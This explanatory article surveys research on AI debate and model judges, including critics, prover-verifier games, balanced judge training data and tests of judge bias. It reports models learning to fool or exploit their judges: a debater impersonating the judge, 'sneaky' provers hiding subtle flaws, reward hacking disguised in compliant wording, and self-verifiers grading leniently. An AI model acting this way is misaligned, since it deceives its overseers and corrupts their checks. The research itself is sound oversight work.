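For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. An open-weight Qwen model judged the debates. If the solutions are ranked from worst to best, the chance that best-of-n picks the one at rank *r* out of *N* is

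(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the judge's top-ranked solution has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a random pick. Reversing the formula selects the critiques that most damage a solution.

On programming problems, selecting the solutions that most impressed the judge raised their win rate but made them less likely to be correct. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy, but selecting the most effective critiques produced no clear further gain over ordinary ones. A rebuttal helped on the programming problems and on visual puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs. The main tests used only 28 questions, so moderate effects could easily have gone unnoticed.

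This result seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiment, where a fixed critic did no better than the baseline in preliminary runs and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic had to learn along with Alice. Best-of-n may put less pressure on the judge because it selects responses to each question separately. A model therefore cannot learn one trick that works on every question, whereas the DeepMind model learned to impersonate the judge. A fixed critic may catch ordinary errors but miss a tactic that training has reinforced thousands of times.

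One published example shows how an effective critique can mislead. A program used a made-up formula to predict how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a network. An ordinary critique failed to find a case where the formula was wrong, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique worked through the case of a centre point with two neighbours. It put the answer at 4, while the formula gave 6, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The formula was wrong, but the exact figure that persuaded the judge was also wrong. The correct answer is 5, because reaching the first neighbour from the centre takes one step and reaching the second takes four more on average.

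The judge could also be too suspicious. To save money, the researchers turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so critics searched for errors in front of the judge. A critic would often claim several flaws and retract them before finding a real one. By then, according to Arcadia Alignment, the judge was very suspicious of the critic. Although its prompt contained no warning about rhetoric, the judge had inferred from the false alarms that the critic was unreliable, so it discounted the real error. Private reasoning, which the DeepMind debaters had, lets a critic discard bad ideas before the judge sees them.

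### A judge trained to agree less

None of these judges had been trained to distrust rhetoric. The nearest case is an older experiment in which researchers trained a judge partly to stop it from agreeing too readily. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used multiple-choice questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One debater defended the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one.

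Arnesen and colleagues also trained a "consultant", a model that argues for one answer with no opponent. It defended the right answer half the time, so a judge with no other information should agree with it half the time. An untrained GPT-4 Turbo judge agreed 72% of the time, so they fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts, which also made its stated confidence more accurate.

They then trained the debaters, versions of Llama 3 8B. At each turn, a debater wrote two alternative speeches, and training made it more likely to produce the one that later left the judge more confident in its side. The fully trained debaters won 67% of their debates against other versions of the model, up from 31% before this stage. They also raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

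The debaters mostly learned to provide evidence. Their speeches contained 96% more quoted words than before. The consultant seems to have quoted less, although that change was barely significant, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. The debaters' new methods also worked on a different judge. Across versions of the debaters, success with the trained judge had a correlation of 0.98 with success with an untrained GPT-4o. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the peculiarities of one judge.

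Differences between the tasks may explain much of why these debaters learned to quote while the critics in the later experiments learned to shout. This judge could see the story only through quotations, so they were valuable as evidence, and each side had its own answer to support. In many debates, a critic of mathematics has to argue against a correct solution and has no evidence to offer. There is less sign that the debaters learned to refute each other, since the judge was just as accurate when each side spoke only once and could not reply.

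The consultant's results come closest to showing adaptation to a corrected judge. After fine-tuning, the judge went from agreeing with the consultant too often to agreeing too seldom, only 36% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues suspect that the model's speeches were weaker than those in the judge's training material, or just unfamiliar, so this may not be overcorrection. Training the consultant then overcame the judge's extra scepticism and raised the consultant's success to about 50%, but the judge became no better at telling when the consultant was right.

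## Ways to keep a judge's distrust accurate

Developers can guard against overcorrection and adaptation by having the judge check claims, balancing the examples it learns from, retraining it as debaters change, and testing it for both too much and too little distrust. Researchers have tested these remedies only in related settings.

### Checking claims instead of discounting tone

In the ledger debate, a judge that checks claims would look up lines 41 and 187 and compare the delivery note numbers, whatever tone Alice used. The judge would not penalize her confidence or reward Bob's hedging. Checking therefore counters overcorrection and removes the reward for copying a trusted style.

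Elasky and colleagues studied this kind of judging on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, the same model acting as critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge labelled the answer right or wrong. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer with no critic.

They scored the judge with macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for right and wrong answers. For right answers, precision is the share of the judge's "right" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of right answers that it labels "right". F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. F1 for wrong answers is calculated the same way. If 60.8% of answers are right and a judge accepts everything, its accuracy is 60.8%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378, because its F1 is 0.756 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

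The critic improved macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of the five debater-judge pairings. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with critic | Checking, no critic | Checking, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
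| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone and the judge verifies the critic's opinion instead of summarising it as testimony. Both conditions failed in the last two pairings, so the experiment cannot show how much each one matters.

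Where the critic helped, the judges accepted fewer wrong answers and their false rejection rate stayed roughly flat, whereas a higher threshold would have raised it. Opus 4.5 started out too strict and tended to reject right answers when it saw no arguments. The largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more right answers, so checking can also correct a judge that is already too suspicious.

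A commenter on a blog post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal objected that macro-F1 can favour a judge just for dividing its labels more evenly. They replied in *When does debate help a weak judge?* by recalculating the results with Youden's J, the correct rejection rate minus the false rejection rate, which is zero for any judge that guesses. By then they had added mathematics problems, and debate had helped in five of eight pairings. J improved significantly in all five.

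The blog post also contains the best objection to relying on checking. The Qwen3.5-35B judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right, but only 0.466 when the critic was wrong. For two other judges, recall fell by 0.25 and 0.34. Some decline is expected, because critics probably make more mistakes on harder questions. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were largely "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, even though their prompts told them to verify the solution themselves. The high checking rates in the table do not rule this out, because they exclude wrong verdicts.

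A judge that defers to the critic gives debaters a new weakness to exploit. The critics in these tests could agree with the proposer and were not trained to win, but a critic rewarded for every rejected answer could learn to sound like a reliable checker. However, the DeepMind judge kept checking solutions late in training when critiques had a word limit.

Adding judges may not help if they share the same weakness. Carro and colleagues tried groups of three to seven AI judges and found no significant improvement in accuracy. When all the judges in a group were copies of one model, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

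### Balancing styles across right and wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues trained judges on data in which a style had been added only to bad answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) measured the effects of this kind of data for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They took pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the worse answer, and trained four reward models to prefer the better one. They then compared the models' choices on new pairs with the majority choice of three people.

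The training reduced disagreement with people by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before the training, the models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both increases to "overcorrection". The changes are small, they were measured on 100 pairs per feature, and the standard is human preference rather than correctness. They are still more direct evidence of overcorrection than the gains on Zhou and colleagues' one-sided test.

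Some researchers still use one-sided data. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies superficial features that a reward model favours, then adds each feature to the worse answer and leaves the better one unchanged.

The table shows how this can reverse a judge's preference. It starts with the earlier example, in which 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones sound confident, and assumes 100 answers of each kind.

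| Training data | Confident, right | Confident, wrong | Hedged, right | Hedged, wrong | Confident answers that are right | Hedged answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 57% | 33% |
| All wrong answers made confident | 80 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 44% | 100% |
| Balanced | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |

In the second row, every hedged answer is right, so a judge improves its score by trusting hedged answers. In the balanced row, neither style predicts correctness, so a judge gains nothing by favouring one. The simplest way to balance the data is to write every answer, right or wrong, in both styles.

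Balancing also hides that confidence was originally a sign of correctness. A judge that learns to ignore tone loses about 5 percentage points of accuracy on the pairs where only one answer sounds confident. That loss may be acceptable, since debaters who copy a confident tone would make it less informative anyway, and deliberately giving it less weight can discourage them from copying it.

Developers need to include full explanations equally often with right and wrong answers, and leave the real mistakes in the explanations for wrong answers. The judge then benefits from reading the explanations, but not from trusting or distrusting them in general.

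Another approach teaches the judge when two answers deserve the same score. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) pairs two answers to one question with an unrelated question and labels the result a tie. A reward model that had learned to favour bullet points would prefer an answer that used them, even though neither answer is relevant. The tie label teaches it to stop rewarding bullet points in these examples, without teaching it to penalise them.

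In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue against relying on balanced data. In their example dataset, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often in both classes, but a model can still score perfectly by memorising the phrases, and then misread "not very good". Similarly, confidence and length could each be balanced across right and wrong answers in a judge's data while most short, confident answers were still wrong. Preventing this would require right and wrong examples of every combination of features, and five features that are each present or absent make 32 combinations.

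Balancing every combination of words would remove everything a model could learn from. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that models need some of the correlations that balancing removes as a fallback when the context doesn't settle a question. Developers therefore have to choose which features to balance. Debaters can still adapt by using a style that developers didn't balance, so balancing protects better against overcorrection than against adaptation.

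### Retraining the judge as debaters change

If a judge is trained only once, debaters may stop giving the kinds of answers it learned from. Retraining it on their latest answers exposes it to the tricks they have learned since. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI described the best-known version, prover–verifier training, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, to judge them.

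Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its examples came from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
2. The prover trained against that verifier in two roles, set by its prompt. As the "helpful" prover, it earned reward for solutions that were right and convincing. As the "sneaky" prover, it earned reward for solutions that were wrong and convincing.

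Both models then returned to their starting weights, and the next round began with the new solutions added to the verifier's data. The sneaky prover is meant to find the verifier's weaknesses while the developer has an answer key and can correct them.

The sneaky prover needed more training steps to fool each new verifier than the one before. Its early solutions contained obvious nonsense, but later ones were mostly sound, with one subtle flaw. Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over the rounds, people judged the helpful prover's work faster and more accurately, even though they weren't involved in the training.

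The verifier could also learn to recognise the sneaky prover's style instead of checking the mathematics, which is how a distrustful judge comes to penalise confidence. This could have worked well early in training, when the helpful and sneaky provers wrote so differently that a tiny classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly. By the last round, the classifier did little better than chance. Under a different reward, the two provers' styles stayed distinct, and later verifiers were not consistently harder to fool.

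The method lowered accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to be correct. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution so that a verifier could check it. The translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while Kim and Lee's reproduction of the original method reached only 22.3%. The sneaky translator again took longer to fool the second verifier than the first. The experiment had only two rounds and did not test whether people found the solutions easier to check.

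Other recent work supports updating the judge. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that models tended to exploit reward models less when researchers retrained the reward models on new feedback, though each round of retraining helped less. Models that began a round from their already trained weights often failed to recover from early exploitation, and restarting from the original model was more reliable. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a frozen verifier made more errors as the model it judged improved, while a verifier trained alongside the model made fewer.

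Training the judge and debaters together can also go wrong. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) used one model as both writer and verifier, so the model could raise its reward by verifying more leniently. Extra training on examples with known labels only partly prevented this. *$V_1$* (2026) describes a loop in which the writer produces empty or obviously wrong answers because they are easy for the verifier to judge. Developers can avoid both problems by using a separate model as the judge and not rewarding it for the debaters' success.

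Retraining can also make the judge and the debaters alternate between confidence and hedging. Suppose the first debaters present 90% of their wrong answers and 60% of their right ones confidently. A judge trained on these debates learns to favour hedging, so the next debaters hedge. If the judge then learns only from the new debates, it comes to favour confidence again.

| Debates the judge learns from | Right answers that sound confident | Wrong answers that sound confident | Style the judge learns to favour |
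|---|---|---|---|
| First round only | 60% | 90% | Hedged |
| Second round only | 40% | 10% | Confident |
| Both rounds equally | 50% | 50% | Neither |

Keeping old debates in the training mixture, as Kirchner and colleagues did, breaks the cycle in this example. The rounds will rarely cancel out so exactly, so rebalancing the styles at each update is safer.

Experiments have shown new exploits replacing old ones, but they have not shown a return to an earlier style. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), filters and a length-based reward stopped some simple tricks but "introduced other hacks". *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes models that went through many rounds of patches and whose later outputs often used the same exploit in wording that looked more compliant. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a model and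 its evaluator can adapt to each other until the result is a stable form of reward hacking that is harder to see.

The main objection is that retraining needs trustworthy labels, which are scarce for the questions debate is meant to settle. Kirchner and colleagues had an answer key for every problem. For harder questions, a developer could pay experts to investigate a sample of debates, or train the judge on subjects with known answers and hope its skill carries over. If the labels come from people who only read the debates, the judge will learn to favor whatever rhetoric swayed them.

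### Testing for both kinds of error

A developer could test for overcorrection by writing 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, each in a confident and a hedged version with the same content. The judge then accepts or rejects each of the 400 versions. The invented results below compare a judge before and after training to distrust rhetoric.

| Judge | Confident right answers rejected | Hedged right answers rejected | Confident wrong answers accepted | Hedged wrong answers accepted |
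|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 25% | 45% | 25% |
| After | 35% | 10% | 10% | 40% |

A one-sided test, with only confident wrong answers, would show a large improvement, because the judge now accepts 10% of them instead of 45%. Overall accuracy also rises, from 74% to 76%. But the judge used to reject right answers less often when they sounded confident, and now it rejects confident right answers more than three times as often as hedged ones. It also accepts more hedged wrong answers than before, so the training did more than raise its threshold, which would have made it reject more answers in both styles.

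With 100 answers in each group, chance could produce a gap of about 11 points, so detecting a mild prejudice would take more answers. Testing how the judge treats length requires both padded and usefully long answers, like Soumik's two sets of pairs. If the judge will be choosing between two answers, the developer should instead show it pairs of right and wrong answers, with each combination of styles.

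These 400 answers cannot show whether the debaters have adapted, because a frozen judge would give the same verdicts on them at every stage of training. The developer also needs new answers from the debaters to questions that have an answer key but are not used in training. The next table assumes that the distrustful judge keeps the error rates above while the debaters learn to hedge.

| Stage of debater training | Right answers hedged | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy if half are right |
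|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 25% | 32.5% | 17.5% | 75.0% |
| Middle | 50% | 80% | 22.5% | 34.0% | 71.8% |
| Late | 95% | 95% | 11.3% | 38.5% | 75.1% |

By the end, the judge accepts more than twice as many wrong answers as at the start, but its accuracy is unchanged because it also rejects fewer right ones. A developer who recorded only accuracy would miss the adaptation. The judge still accepts 40% of hedged wrong answers, so the increase comes entirely from the debaters' change of style. If that rate had also risen, it would mean the debaters had found some other way to persuade the judge.

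Wang's experiment on school mathematics shows why a developer should record such figures from the start. As one small model trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge, the judge's acceptance rate for the model's answers to new problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the model's accuracy on those problems fell from 33% to 25%. Wang fixed each judge's threshold before training and tracked how many wrong answers passed it. Lyu and colleagues likewise counted only increases from the first step, so that they would not mistake a judge's original errors for exploitation. They also tested their measurements on a judge with a deliberate flaw, and the measurements detected a model exploiting it.

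A judge that passes a small test can still fail in use. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 software directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, it agreed only 51.9% of the time. Developers should therefore keep the test answers out of the judge's training, and write new ones if they use the test results to adjust the judge.

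The larger limitation is that a prepared test covers only the styles and tricks its designers thought of. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to difficult science questions before the smaller Haiku 4.5. Sonnet succeeded 6.1% of the time, and 9.1% when it was also told that the verifier was smaller and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. These figures cover only two sets of instructions, and a debater trained against Haiku might do much better.

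A stronger test is to train a new debater solely to win with wrong answers, and count how many training steps it needs. Kirchner and colleagues ran this test on their finished verifiers with three different rewards. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted every attack after the first round of training, for as long as 8,000 steps. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round. Kirchner and colleagues caution that there is no simple way to show that a verifier would withstand every possible sneaky prover.
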